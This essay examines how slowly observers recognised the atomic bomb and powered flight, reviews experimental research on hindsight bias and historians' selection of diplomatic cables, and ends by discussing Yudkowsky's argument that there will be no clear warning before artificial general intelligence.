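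The American government committed itself fully in September 1942, when it gave the project top priority and put General Leslie Groves in charge. Fermi's reactor ran for the first time on 2 December, under a sports stadium in Chicago. Szilard shook Fermi's hand and told him the date would go down as a "black day in the history of mankind".

The reactor showed that a chain reaction was possible, to which Fermi had given a ten per cent chance. It provided less evidence that a bomb would work, because it used slow neutrons and a uranium-235 bomb needed a fast reaction. It did show that one could make plutonium in quantity. Plutonium, a new element that forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, can also fuel a bomb, and a chemist can separate it from uranium far more easily than anyone can separate two isotopes. Groves had already been at work for over two months by then, so anyone who had waited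 for a working chain reaction before taking the bomb seriously would have been slower than the government funding it.

### How the signs disappeared

In 1939 a newspaper reader could have known that physicists were discussing a bomb. The news agency Science Service mentioned a possible explosive chain reaction in a headline on 24 February, and the *New York Times* ran an article on large fission explosions on 29 April. Governments also learned about it through open publication. Weart finds that the French research paper of 22 April prompted Thomson to warn the British government and German physicists to write to the education ministry and the war office in Berlin.

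Szilard had tried to prevent this. That spring he and his friends asked laboratories outside the dictatorships to send their papers to journals as usual but delay the printing. Most British and American physicists agreed, but Joliot's team refused. Its members doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact urged by two refugees. They had also read an American press report that wrongly implied the secret was already public.

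French, German and British scientists stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, which Szilard had been unable to persuade them to do. American journals continued until 15 June 1940, when the *Physical Review* printed a paper on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. Physicists protested, including some in Britain. Within weeks Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, had persuaded journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. The government took no part in this. In April, an admiral had suggested to Szilard that the scientists censor themselves.

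The effect of the secrecy is hard to judge. Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, and reluctantly kept the measurement to themselves. German physicists got the same measurement wrong, so they gave up on graphite, a form of carbon, and relied on heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord, however, reports that Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and that the countries that needed it apparently did not notice. A paper by Fermi would have been harder to miss, but it would have helped German physicists only if they had read it and believed it.

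Ord says secrecy also alerted the Soviets, who realised that the Americans must be working on a bomb when the names of leading physicists and chemists vanished from the journals. He dates this to 1940 and doesn't say who noticed. Most accounts credit Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, and place it in early 1942. The later date is more plausible because American papers on fission had kept appearing until the middle of 1940.

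Flerov's inference was good but not conclusive, since radar and other war work also took physicists away from their usual research. If the silence in the journals was three times as likely with a weapons programme as with other war work alone, someone who had put the chance of a programme at one in two should have raised it to three in four. The Soviet leadership already had stronger evidence. John Cairncross, a British official who spied for Moscow, had sent it a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941.

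### Farm Hall

When the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, the British were holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge fitted with hidden microphones. They included Otto Hahn, the discoverer of fission, and Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German uranium project. Heisenberg did not believe the six o'clock news. He said he could not imagine that the Americans had obtained the two tons of uranium-235 he thought a bomb needed.

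Hahn asked Heisenberg why he used to say that a bomb needed 50 kilograms if he now thought it needed two tons. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* reports that Heisenberg had at various times given figures from ten kilograms to several tons, and once said "about the size of a pineapple", which is roughly correct. He may also have written the army report of 1942, though that is only an assumption. The physicist Hans Bethe concluded from the two-ton estimate that Heisenberg could not have been working on a weapon. Carelessness would also explain the contradictions, since Heisenberg seems never to have cared enough about the number to settle on one.

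The Germans were surprised even though their army had an estimate in 1942 that was about as good as the American committee's. They had not known that the United States would build the plants to separate the uranium, or that the project would employ about 125,000 people at its peak. Their own project had received only moderate support and still had no working reactor when Allied troops arrived.

### Who knew, and when

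The detection lag depends on the starting date. Fission made a bomb conceivable in December 1938, and newspapers were discussing one within about two months. A workable design dates from March 1940, and the lags differ after that.

| Observer | Signs available | Recognised a practicable bomb | Lag from March 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUD Committee | The memorandum and its own research | By July 1941 | Up to 16 months |
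| American scientific leaders | MAUD report, Oliphant's visit | Autumn 1941 | About 18 months |
| Soviet leadership | Spies' reports from September 1941 | 1942, when it expanded its programme | About 2 years |
| Flerov, outside the secret | Silence in the journals | Early 1942 | About 2 years |
| Heisenberg | His project's own estimates | August 1945 | Nearly 5½ years |
| The public | Press reports of 1939, then almost nothing | August 1945 | Nearly 5½ years |

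These lags are approximate, and counting from March 1940 is generous to Frisch and Peierls, whose critical mass was wrong. Counting from the MAUD report instead would shorten every later lag by 16 months but would not change the order, which follows access to information much more closely than skill in physics. Heisenberg was a far more eminent physicist than Flerov but recognised the bomb more than three years after him.

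Insiders were also slow to judge another country's programme. Frisch and Peierls feared in 1940 that Germany was already developing the weapon, since all the theoretical data had been published. They suggested watching for German purchases of uranium, activity at the mines in Czechoslovakia, and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, who had invented the best method of separating isotopes. Ord is puzzled that the British and Americans then spied so little on the German project. Fear of a German bomb had started the Allied programme. By Byers's account, the lack of any sign of one did not begin to ease that fear until the winter of 1943–44.

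## Powered flight, 1896–1908

Orville and Wilbur Wright, bicycle makers from Dayton, Ohio, first flew a powered machine on 17 December 1903. In 1904 and 1905 they flew over a cow pasture beside an electric railway, in plain view of the passengers. Yet most people did not accept that the brothers could fly until Wilbur gave demonstrations in France in August 1908. Secrecy explains much less of this delay than it does for the atomic bomb, which governments had hidden from the public.

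Accounts of this delay usually list eminent people who are said to have called flight impossible, but several of them had made narrower claims.

### What the sceptics denied

Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*, a typical list of failed predictions, opens by attributing the sentence "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible" to the physicist Lord Kelvin in 1895, without giving a source. Kelvin's doubts are better documented in a letter he wrote on 8 December 1896 to Baden Baden-Powell, an army officer who had invited him to join the Aeronautical Society. In the letter, which Pritchard reproduces in *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow*, Kelvin wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning" and expected nothing good from the trials he had heard of.

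Kelvin gave no argument in his letter, and the society he was declining to join had five guineas and had just lost six of its eleven council members. According to OpenMind, though, he still held this view in 1902, when he told a newspaper that he had no hopes for aeroplanes or gliders, and by then he had given up on balloons too.

Baden-Powell wrote in 1897 that aerial navigation would "very probably" feature in the next great war, and imagined a hostile "aerostat" over St Paul's. An aerostat is a balloon or airship, so his prediction was closer to the Zeppelin raids of 1915 than to the aeroplane.

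The American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued mainly from geometry in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901). If an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, its weight rises eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing must carry twice the load. Newcomb concluded that the first successful flyer would be a watchmaker's work and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought inventors would need "some new metal or some new force" to carry a man.

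Newcomb's geometry is correct. The Wrights had found as boys that larger copies of a toy helicopter flew worse. For any given materials and engines, the geometry implies a largest workable size, but Newcomb did not calculate it. Lift also rises with the square of speed, so a wing with twice the load needs to move only about 40% faster. Newcomb's remark about an insect was already out of date, because in 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown an unmanned steam-driven model weighing about 25 pounds for more than half a mile.

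In October 1903 Newcomb also objected that only speed holds an aeroplane up, so the pilot could never safely stop: "Once he stops he falls a dead mass." Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints the objection. A pilot can land first and lose the speed on the ground, as glider pilots had been doing for a decade. Newcomb could have learned this from the specialist literature. The Wrights had made somewhere between 700 and 1,000 glides in the autumn of 1902, and Ptak (2020) describes a German survey, written in about March 1903, that reported these flights and praised the pilots' exact control.

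But Newcomb left open the possibility of human flight. Todayinsci quotes a sentence from the same article in which he thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would discover natural forces able to carry people between continents faster than a bird. His best-known denial was only that any combination of known substances, machines and forces could make a practicable machine in which men could "fly long distances". The Wrights' 852-foot flight did not refute that. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted the denial in 1911, when Harry Atwood had just refuted it by flying that route in an aeroplane with an ordinary petrol engine. In 1919, when two airmen crossed the Atlantic non-stop, the distance record jumped far ahead of its trend.

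People kept telling Newcomb that, after so many wonders, nothing was impossible. He replied that this was a poor inference about "a wonder long sought and never found", and that the great inventions of the nineteenth century had mostly been things nobody had thought to ask for. This was a fair use of a reference class, but he was wrong to rely on it when Langley's models and the gliders offered direct evidence.

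The most quoted denial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, appeared in the *New York Times* on 9 October 1903, two days after Langley's full-sized machine dropped straight into the Potomac with his assistant, Charles Manly, aboard. *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to learn to fly well, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. Reasoning that a machine cannot try to fly as a bird does, it multiplied both figures by a thousand and got "from one million to ten million years".

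The figure of ten million years was a joke, and nobody should score it as a forecast. The writer was serious in the last line, which suggested that people might employ their effort more profitably. The paper repeated that advice on 10 December, after Langley's machine had crashed again. Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) quotes the editorial, which urged Langley to stop wasting his time and money on airships. The writer was right about Langley's machine, but this editorial is a better example of failed judgement than the joke because he meant it and the Wrights flew a week later.

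### Believers who backed the wrong machine

Many competent people expected success. Octave Chanute, a Chicago engineer who had written the standard history of flying machines, tested gliders whose wings moved automatically to restore balance. In *Chanute Experiments* he reported that he had worked out two ways of doing this "to a probable success". Langley was confident enough to go straight from models to a machine carrying a man.

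Langley and Chanute were both right that people would fly, but neither had the design that worked. Langley concentrated on power, and Chanute wanted a machine that balanced itself. The Wrights explained in The Century in 1908 that they chose instead to build a machine that did not right itself, and let the pilot balance it by twisting the wings. Someone who trusted Langley in 1903 would have been right about the decade but would have backed a machine that fell into the river twice.

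### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Lists of failed predictions often include Wilbur Wright, who is supposed to have said in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years. The only evidence is a speech he gave to the Aéro-Club de France in 1908, in which he confessed to saying this to Orville. Aird notes in *Failures in technology forecasting?* that the remark may have been a real forecast or a burst of frustration. Wilbur could also have remembered it, seven years later, as more definite than it was, or made it up to improve the story. A critic replied that the alternatives to a real forecast were pure speculation. Aird offered no evidence for them, but some exists.

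The summer of 1901 certainly went badly for the Wrights. Their new glider lifted far less than they had calculated, and they concluded that the published tables of air pressure were wrong. They recalled in The Century that the experiments were "far from encouraging" and that everyone in the field was "groping in the dark". This account makes some such remark believable, although it too dates from 1908.

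*The Wright Brothers*, a chapter from an old history of aviation, quotes a lecture Wilbur gave to engineers in Chicago in September 1901, within weeks of the supposed remark. He said that people already knew how to build adequate wings and engines, and that only balance and steering remained to be solved. Once someone had solved that problem, "the age of flying machines will have arrived". This doesn't sound like someone who had ruled out flight for the next half-century, though he gave no date and could still have expected balance to take decades. That winter the brothers measured the air pressure on nearly fifty model wings.

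Wilbur probably said something like this in a low moment and soon stopped believing it, if he ever had. The remark shows how discouraging the work was, but it is very weak evidence of how well inventors forecast.

Wilbur did put another forecast in writing, that an independent solution would take at least five years. He held to it in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, noting that French experimenters had still not surpassed the Wrights about two years after predicting that they would do so within three months. His forecast proved somewhat too pessimistic about the French, whose pilots had passed the Wrights' 1905 distance by 1909. But the French were hardly independent, since they had been reading Chanute's descriptions of the Wright gliders since 1903.

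### Good reasons for disbelief

By 1903 newspapers had been reporting failed flying machines for years. Hiram Maxim had spent $100,000 and given up. Clément Ader's machine, built with French government money, had failed. The glider pilots Otto Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher had died in crashes. The Wrights thought the public by then grouped people who believed in flight with the inventors of perpetual motion.

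There were false reports as well. History's Newsstand Blog's *Sure it does…* reproduces an 1898 magazine article headed "A New Flying Machine That Flies". According to *Flying Cars and Food Pills*, hundreds of people gathered in Jersey City in 1897 to watch Gustave Whitehead take off, but he did not. In 1901 more than a hundred newspapers repeated a report that he had flown in Connecticut, but aviation historians reject it.

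Suppose a reader in January 1904 remembered twenty reports of powered flight (an invented number), all false. He might reasonably have given the next one about a one in twenty chance of being true. To reach even odds, he would have needed evidence about twenty times as likely if the Wrights had flown as if they had not. A short news item about two unknown men on a remote beach, with five witnesses, was much weaker evidence than that.

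Many people also failed to see what was new. The Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont had steered an airship round the Eiffel Tower in 1901. A flight round a field in Ohio would have seemed minor to anyone who did not distinguish a powered balloon from a machine held up by its wings.

### How recognition spread

People who already followed the subject believed the Wrights quickly. Early in 1904 a French experimenter, apparently the army captain Ferdinand Ferber, read Chanute's description of the December flights. He replied that the experiment was less grand than he had heard but was "a new fact", according to a letter from Chanute in *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*. That March, Chanute wrote in The Popular Science Monthly (1904) that the brothers seemed to have produced a successful flying machine. The same month A. I. Root, who sold beekeeping supplies, told the readers of *Gleanings in Bee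 Culture* about the flights.

The Wrights invited reporters to the pasture outside Dayton that spring, and about a dozen came. Fred Kelly, the brothers' authorised biographer, wrote that the machine rose five or six feet and travelled sixty. The Wrights' own account is less flattering and was written closer to the event. In it, the engine misfired and the machine slid off the end of its track without rising. The next day it glided sixty feet, and the reporters understandably lost interest.

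The newspapers are easier to blame for missing what followed. Wilbur flew a complete circle on 20 September 1904, with Root watching, and flew 24 miles in 38 minutes on 5 October 1905. For *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown*, Kelly tracked down Dan Kumler, who had been city editor of the *Dayton Daily News*. Kumler remembered railway passengers coming to his office to ask why the paper had printed nothing about the flights they had seen. "We just didn't believe it," he said. Kelly himself, as a young reporter eleven miles from the field, had seen an item about the Wrights in a village weekly and taken it for nonsense.

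Editors left the story out because they believed flight was impossible, so the lack of coverage was almost no evidence of whether anyone was flying in the pasture. But outsiders could reasonably assume that the papers would report a flying machine if there were one, so the lack of coverage then discouraged further coverage.

The United States War Department was slow for a different reason. In October 1905 its Board of Ordnance told the Wrights that it would do nothing until somebody produced a machine that could fly horizontally and carry an operator. The Wrights already had such a machine, but nobody from the board went to see it. The brothers feared that if they demonstrated it before they had a contract, rivals could copy the design.

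Late that year they offered France terms that avoided most of this difficulty. In another letter to Chanute, Wright gave the price as one million francs, payable only after the machine had flown fifty kilometres within an hour in front of French officials. A fraud would have little to gain from such an offer, so the offer was itself good evidence. Testing it would have taken a sceptical government little more than its officials' time.

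In December 1905 a private inquiry confirmed within a day that the Wright brothers had flown. Frank Lahm, an American balloonist in Paris, cabled family in Ohio to investigate, and his brother-in-law, Henry Weaver, took up the request. It was too late in the season to see a flight, so Weaver interviewed witnesses in Dayton. A banker's four-year-old son ran round the room imitating the propeller, and a neighbouring farmer said he had watched the machine circle until he thought it would never stop. Weaver was convinced, but when Lahm read his letter to the Aéro-Club, most of the members were not. Several Frenchmen were building machines, and the club hoped that one of them would be the first to fly.

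*Scientific American* was also slow to recognise the Wrights' progress. It did not use an eyewitness account that Root had offered. By Kelly's account, its review of 1905 credited the Wrights only with a half-mile flight the year before. In October 1906 it printed a reader's argument, more than a column long, that "man may fly within a few years". Its editor had learned more by early 1907, when someone sent President Roosevelt a clipping from the magazine. Roosevelt marked it "Investigate", and the board wrote one or two letters.

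By then the Wrights were no longer flying. They had stopped in October 1905, partly because their flights were attracting crowds and partly, according to The Henry Ford's *The Wrights*, because they feared that rivals would steal the design. They did not fly again until May 1908. Kelly insisted that the brothers were never secretive, which is fair for the two seasons at Dayton. But anyone who became curious in 1906 had to rely on testimony, as Weaver had.

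The gap misled even sympathetic observers. On 13 January 1908 Henri Farman won a prize in France for flying a closed circuit of one kilometre. Wilbur Wright had flown nearly forty times that distance more than two years earlier, yet in February a New Zealand editorial, *The Progress of Aviation*, put Farman's performances "at the head" of the field.

Early in 1908, before the public was convinced, the War Department agreed to buy a Wright aeroplane if it passed a set of tests. On 8 August, Wilbur flew near Le Mans before a crowd that included many members of the Aéro-Club. Ernest Archdeacon, a leading French doubter, publicly made amends. In November Wright (1908) wrote to Chanute that the French seemed to be making up for their "former abuse".

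The public's delay in recognising powered flight is usually given as nearly five years, counted from the flights of December 1903, the longest of which lasted 59 seconds in a straight line. Counted from October 1905, when the Wrights had a machine that could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour, the delay was 34 months, and the brothers did not fly for 31 of them. The delay is hardest to excuse in 1904 and 1905, when the Wrights were flying at Dayton and an editor could have taken a train there to check the story.

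Some people who accepted that the Wrights could fly still doubted that the machine would be useful. Alexander Graham Bell, one of the first scientists to believe them, said in 1907 that at 34 miles an hour an aeroplane would always be too dangerous to be practical. In September 1908, five weeks after Le Mans, Tesla told the *New York Times* that journalists were losing their sense of perspective, and that the successful heavier-than-air flyer would be a different kind of machine (*Tesla on Aeroplanes*, 1908).

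## Hindsight bias: the experiments and the archives

Many of the people quoted in histories of the atomic bomb and the aeroplane gave their accounts after they knew the outcome, and nearly everyone who has judged them since has known it too. In the early 1970s Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist writing his doctoral dissertation in Jerusalem, began to measure how much knowing an outcome changes a person's view of what came before it.

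### The Gurkha war experiment

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975) reports three experiments on Israeli students. In the first, the students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One event was the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The students read that the Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men but fought bravely in mountains that suited them, and that the British officers were slow to learn caution.

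One group read nothing more. Four other groups each read an extra sentence stating that one of the outcomes had really happened. The British won, so three of these groups received false information.

| Outcome | Probability from students who read no outcome | Probability from students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
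| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Each group rated its own outcome as more likely than the uninformed students did. The four groups' probabilities for their own outcomes added up to about 171%, though only one of those outcomes could have happened.

These shifts were larger than usual. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, which also covered a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. Students gave the reported outcome a higher probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading that something had happened roughly doubled the odds they gave it, which would turn a 10% chance into 18%. Only about 2% of the students who read an outcome called it certain.

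It isn't always a mistake to raise a probability after learning the outcome. Someone who draws two red balls and two blue ones from an urn of unknown mixture, and then a third blue one, should think blue balls more common than he did before the last draw. Roese and Vohs (2012), in their research review *Hindsight Bias*, say that whether it is a mistake depends on what the person uses the knowledge for. A doctor who sees a tumour on today's X-ray should treat it, but should not blame a colleague who saw only last year's. Similarly, knowing that fission works gives us good reason to build reactors, but it shouldn't make us think less of Rutherford.

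In his second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, which should have removed the effect of anything they had learned from it. The average shift was still 9.2 points, not reliably smaller than in the first experiment. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students, who knew no outcome, had answered. Guesses about the others' estimates for an outcome were 8.7 points higher among students who had read that outcome than among those who had not.

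The second experiment is weaker than these averages suggest. The groups that read an outcome had only 15 to 21 students each, and the results varied widely between events. The shift averaged over 13 points on the psychotherapy cases and about 8 on Atlanta, but only about 1 on the Gurkha war, where the shift went the wrong way for two of the four outcomes. Fischhoff attributed the Gurkha result to sampling error, and he was probably right, since the same war produced a shift of nearly 9 points in the third experiment.

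### Remembering a forecast

In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested whether people remember their own forecasts correctly. In 1972, before President Nixon visited China and then the Soviet Union, they asked Israeli students to estimate the chances of 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme with the Soviets. Weeks or months later, without having warned them, they asked the students to reproduce their original estimates and then to say which events had happened.

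For events they believed had happened, most students remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had. After two weeks, 67% of them erred mainly in that direction, and after three months or more, 84% did. Random errors would have produced about 50%. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% mainly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which could easily be chance.

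Some of the errors were large. Students who had given an event a 20% chance, and later believed it had happened, remembered giving it about 61%, according to a line fitted to the median answers. Ordinary forgetting may explain part of this. A student who had doubted something most of the class expected, then forgot their answer and filled in a typical one, would show the same jump.

The students also forgot how often they had been surprised. They believed that 10% of the events they had given a 0% chance had happened, yet they remembered giving very few of the events that occurred a chance below 30%. Fischhoff and Beyth thought that this would stop people learning from their mistakes. A forecaster who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers giving it 50% may decide to prepare for 50% events in future, and he will be unprepared again the next time an event he gives 30% happens.

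Roese and Vohs distinguish three components of hindsight bias. The first is distorted memory ("I said it would happen"), which the Nixon study measured. The second is a sense of inevitability ("It had to happen"), a belief about the world. This is the component closest to what Fischhoff's first experiment measured. The third is a sense of foreseeability ("I knew it would happen"), a belief about one's own ability to predict. Experimenters have separated the three, though Roese and Vohs call the evidence sparse.

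The difference matters when judging recollections. Wilbur Wright may have misremembered saying that flight was fifty years away, but hindsight bias would have led him to remember expecting success. The sense that an outcome was inevitable depends more on how well people can explain it. According to Roese and Vohs, a coherent story strengthens that sense, and a surprising outcome does so only if people find an explanation that removes the surprise. Popular histories of inventions are full of such explanations.

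### How large is the effect?

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and found a small effect, a correlation of 0.17. They calculated that the bias might change no decisions in some conditions, and the decisions of at most 7 to 27% of people in others. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* and found that judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome differed by an average of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results nearly agree, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.39 means that a person who knows the outcome will rate it as more probable than a person who doesn't about 61% of the time. The effect was smaller for real events and case histories than for almanac questions,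 such as the distance from Minneapolis to Chicago.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's work and two failures. The successful study, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021), came from Gilad Feldman's group. It repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated the same experiment in Brazil with 431 people and a plan registered in advance. They found no significant difference, and the pooled effect across all their comparisons was only 0.12. The other failed replication, by Pinto (2024), also found no significant difference.

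The two reported effects, 0.60 and 0.12, average about 0.44 when weighted by sample size, which is close to the older average. But the gap between them is wider than chance would usually produce in samples of this size, so the effect probably depends on the participants or the materials in ways the average does not show. Hindsight may therefore not distort every judgement of the past, and may distort some more than others.

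A doubling of the odds also explains only part of the belief that the experts missed the obvious. It would raise Fermi's 10% for a chain reaction to 18%, which is still far too low to say that everybody should have seen it coming. People may misjudge a famous event by more than this after hearing it explained for decades. But the way people write histories also contributes a lot to the belief.

### How prophets enter the record

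Until an invention exists, a historian can't look for the people who foresaw it. Searching in this order would mislead readers even if historians had no hindsight bias. If 1,000 writers each guess at random, three times, which of ten technologies will arrive next, on average one of them will be right every time. That writer will seem to have unusual foresight to anyone who hasn't heard of the other 999.

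Accounts of a successful forecast tend to leave out the forecaster's errors, as many accounts of Szilard's patent leave out the double neutron. Fischhoff's experiment showed how this can happen without any intention to flatter. Students rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered, on a seven-point scale. Those who had read that the British won gave an average of 5.8 to the officers' learning caution after "sharp reverses", while those who had read that the Gurkhas won gave it 4.1. A historian who judges relevance in the same way will leave out facts that pointed to a different outcome. Fischhoff quotes the historian R. H. Tawney's complaint that historians make the existing order look inevitable by "dragging into prominence the forces which have triumphed".

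*I knew it all along*, a dissertation on hindsight in written accounts, finds that authors with more hindsight bias write more distorted articles, and that reading these articles can increase the reader's own bias.

Roberta Wohlstetter described the problem before Fischhoff measured it. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), she examined why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised the United States even though its codebreakers had been reading secret Japanese messages. She distinguished signals, the evidence that pointed to the attack, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or conflicting evidence around them. She wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" beforehand. In *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff credits her with showing how critics came to blame Admiral Kimmel, the naval commander, for missing signals buried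 in noise.

Suppose an officer has 50 reports of a coming attack, five for each of ten possible targets (the numbers are invented). After an attack on Hawaii, an inquiry pulls out the five reports about Hawaii, and they look like a consistent warning. But if the attack had hit any of the other nine targets, the inquiry would have found five reports about that one.

The argument shows only that those five reports are weak evidence against Kimmel, because they gave him no more reason to expect an attack on Hawaii than on anywhere else. He might still have been wrong to leave any of the ten targets unprepared. Wohlstetter concluded that planners have to accept uncertainty and make plans that work in spite of it.

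### Danto's chronicler and the cables

In 1965 the philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that has happened or is happening and can analyse it without limit. Danto argued that even this chronicler could not tell which events were historic, because later historians' judgement of an event depends on things that have not happened yet. In December 1938 the chronicler could have recorded every measurement in Otto Hahn's laboratory, but could not have known that they were the first step towards the bombing of Hiroshima.

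But he could have estimated the probability of an atomic bomb. Danto's argument rules out knowing an event's significance in advance, though it leaves open how well anyone can forecast it.

Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) tried to measure this in *Predicting history*, using 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its posts abroad exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, historians chose 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official series *Foreign Relations of the United States*. The researchers estimated how important each cable had seemed at the time from 22 items in its filing data, including its secrecy level, its handling instructions, and the label "Cherokee", which marked cables for the attention of the president or the secretary of state.

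The diplomats' markings gave some indication of which cables were important. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events, such as the Iranian revolution and the Vietnamese invasion of Cambodia. The highest-scoring cables were more than forty times as likely as the average cable to enter the official series, but only four percentage points more likely than the lowest-scoring ones. Historians left out about 96 in every 100 of the highest-scoring cables.

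Risi and colleagues also built a machine-learning model as a stand-in for the ideal chronicler, using the text of the cables as well as the filing data. They trained it on the historians' choices for 1973 to 1978 and used it to predict the choices for 1979. Historians had selected 168 of that year's roughly 320,000 cables.

| Method | Cables flagged as historic | Correct | False alarms | Misses |
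|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomats' markings | 770 | 17 | 753 | 151 |
| Machine-learning model | 200 | 27 | 173 | 141 |

The markings wrongly flagged fewer than one in 400 ordinary cables, but ordinary cables were so common that 98% of the flags were still false alarms. The model's flags were right 13.5% of the time, but it missed 84% of the cables that historians chose. The researchers had set each method to balance false alarms against missed cables. They thought a similar model could find more than 80% of the chosen cables if they allowed more false alarms.

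The model may have been better than the table shows. When the researchers read its 173 false alarms, they found that 83 dealt with the same subjects as its correct choices. Historians had probably picked one cable from a series of similar ones. If those 83 count as correct, 55% of all its alarms were right.

The model's misses are harder to excuse in this way. One was an unclassified administrative cable about a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. The model gave it the second-lowest score of all the cables historians selected. Nothing about the cable's handling suggested that it was important, and scholars value it now because of what later happened to gay rights.

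Two historians chose which markings to count and how to weight them; the diplomats themselves never rated the cables for historical importance. An official may mark a cable urgent only because he needs a reply that night. The editors could not have read all of the nearly two million cables, and if they used the same markings to decide where to look, the diplomats would appear more far-sighted than they were. The number of historic cables also depends partly on how many documents the editors had room for. The model was trained on selections that historians made decades later, an advantage nobody in 1979 could have had.

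Risi and colleagues' results indicate that it is very hard for people and models to pick out a few historic cables from a huge number of ordinary ones. This is more limited than their conclusion that Danto was "substantively correct", because a better model might do better and no score could prove the task impossible. Since the study covers diplomatic cables, it also gives no base rate for how often promising inventions succeed.

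### Remedies

Telling Fischhoff's students to ignore the outcome did little to reduce their hindsight bias. Asking people to consider the opposite, by explaining how events could have turned out differently, seems more promising. Roese and Vohs conclude that considering alternative explanations can reduce the bias. But Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. Both may be right, because Guilbault's comparison combined different methods, which could hide the effect of one that works.

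To use this method, a historian would write an account in which the technology fails, relying only on what people knew at the time. For fission, uranium could release too few neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Taking that possibility seriously makes Fermi's doubts easier to understand, but it doesn't show whether his 10% estimate was right, since almost any outcome has a plausible alternative.

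Written forecasts protect against faulty memory only if somebody goes back and reads them. Fischhoff and Beyth's students had written down exact percentages and still misremembered them. Other students, who had made no forecast and only reconstructed what they would have said, showed much the same bias, so writing a number down did not seem to help people remember their uncertainty.

Scientists who register their predictions before a study may get no such benefit either. Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, surveyed 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. According to Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, they found a correlation of −0.01 between preregistration and how expected the results seemed afterwards. Researchers who preregister may differ from those who don't in other ways, which could have affected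 this result. A registered prediction still lets readers check what the researcher expected, even if it doesn't change how expected the results seem to the researcher.

A forecast needs a date, because otherwise the forecaster can always say the event is still to come. It also needs a probability, since "might" is compatible with any result. Even then, people can disagree about the outcome. The students in the Nixon study often disagreed with one another, and with the press, about what had happened on the trips. A forecaster should therefore state in advance what will count as success and who will decide.

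One forecast with all these details is still weak evidence of skill, so judging a forecaster fairly requires many forecasts, including the failures. If a forecaster seals a hundred predictions in envelopes and later publishes only the ten that came true, every date and probability may be genuine, but the published record will still overstate his accuracy.

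## Arguing from past surprises, and how forecasts by analogy have scored

Several people who warn about the dangers of artificial intelligence have used the stories of Rutherford, Fermi and the Wrights to argue that nobody should feel safe just because experts call a technology distant. Yudkowsky (2017) gives the fullest version of this argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. Some AI researchers proposed waiting until AGI was closer before working on its safety. Yudkowsky replied that they would never get a clear sign that it was time to begin.

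Yudkowsky's title comes from a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% did something about the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argues that fire alarms work because everyone who hears one knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that nothing short of a working AGI would have that effect.

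### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from cases where leading experts misjudged how close a breakthrough was. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that flight was fifty years away, and in 1939 Fermi gave a uranium chain reaction only a ten per cent chance. Everyone else knew less than they did. A breakthrough comes when the best-informed people in the world know enough to make it, so a researcher with average knowledge cannot predict its date from how hard the problem looks to him.

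Yudkowsky also explains why experts go wrong. He thinks that when they say something is fifty years off, they mostly mean they can't see how to do it, and that they would feel the same two years before the breakthrough as fifty years before it. He adds that they judge the difficulty by the tools they have now. He estimated that one graduate student could do in a week almost anything the whole field of neural networks had been able to do five years earlier.

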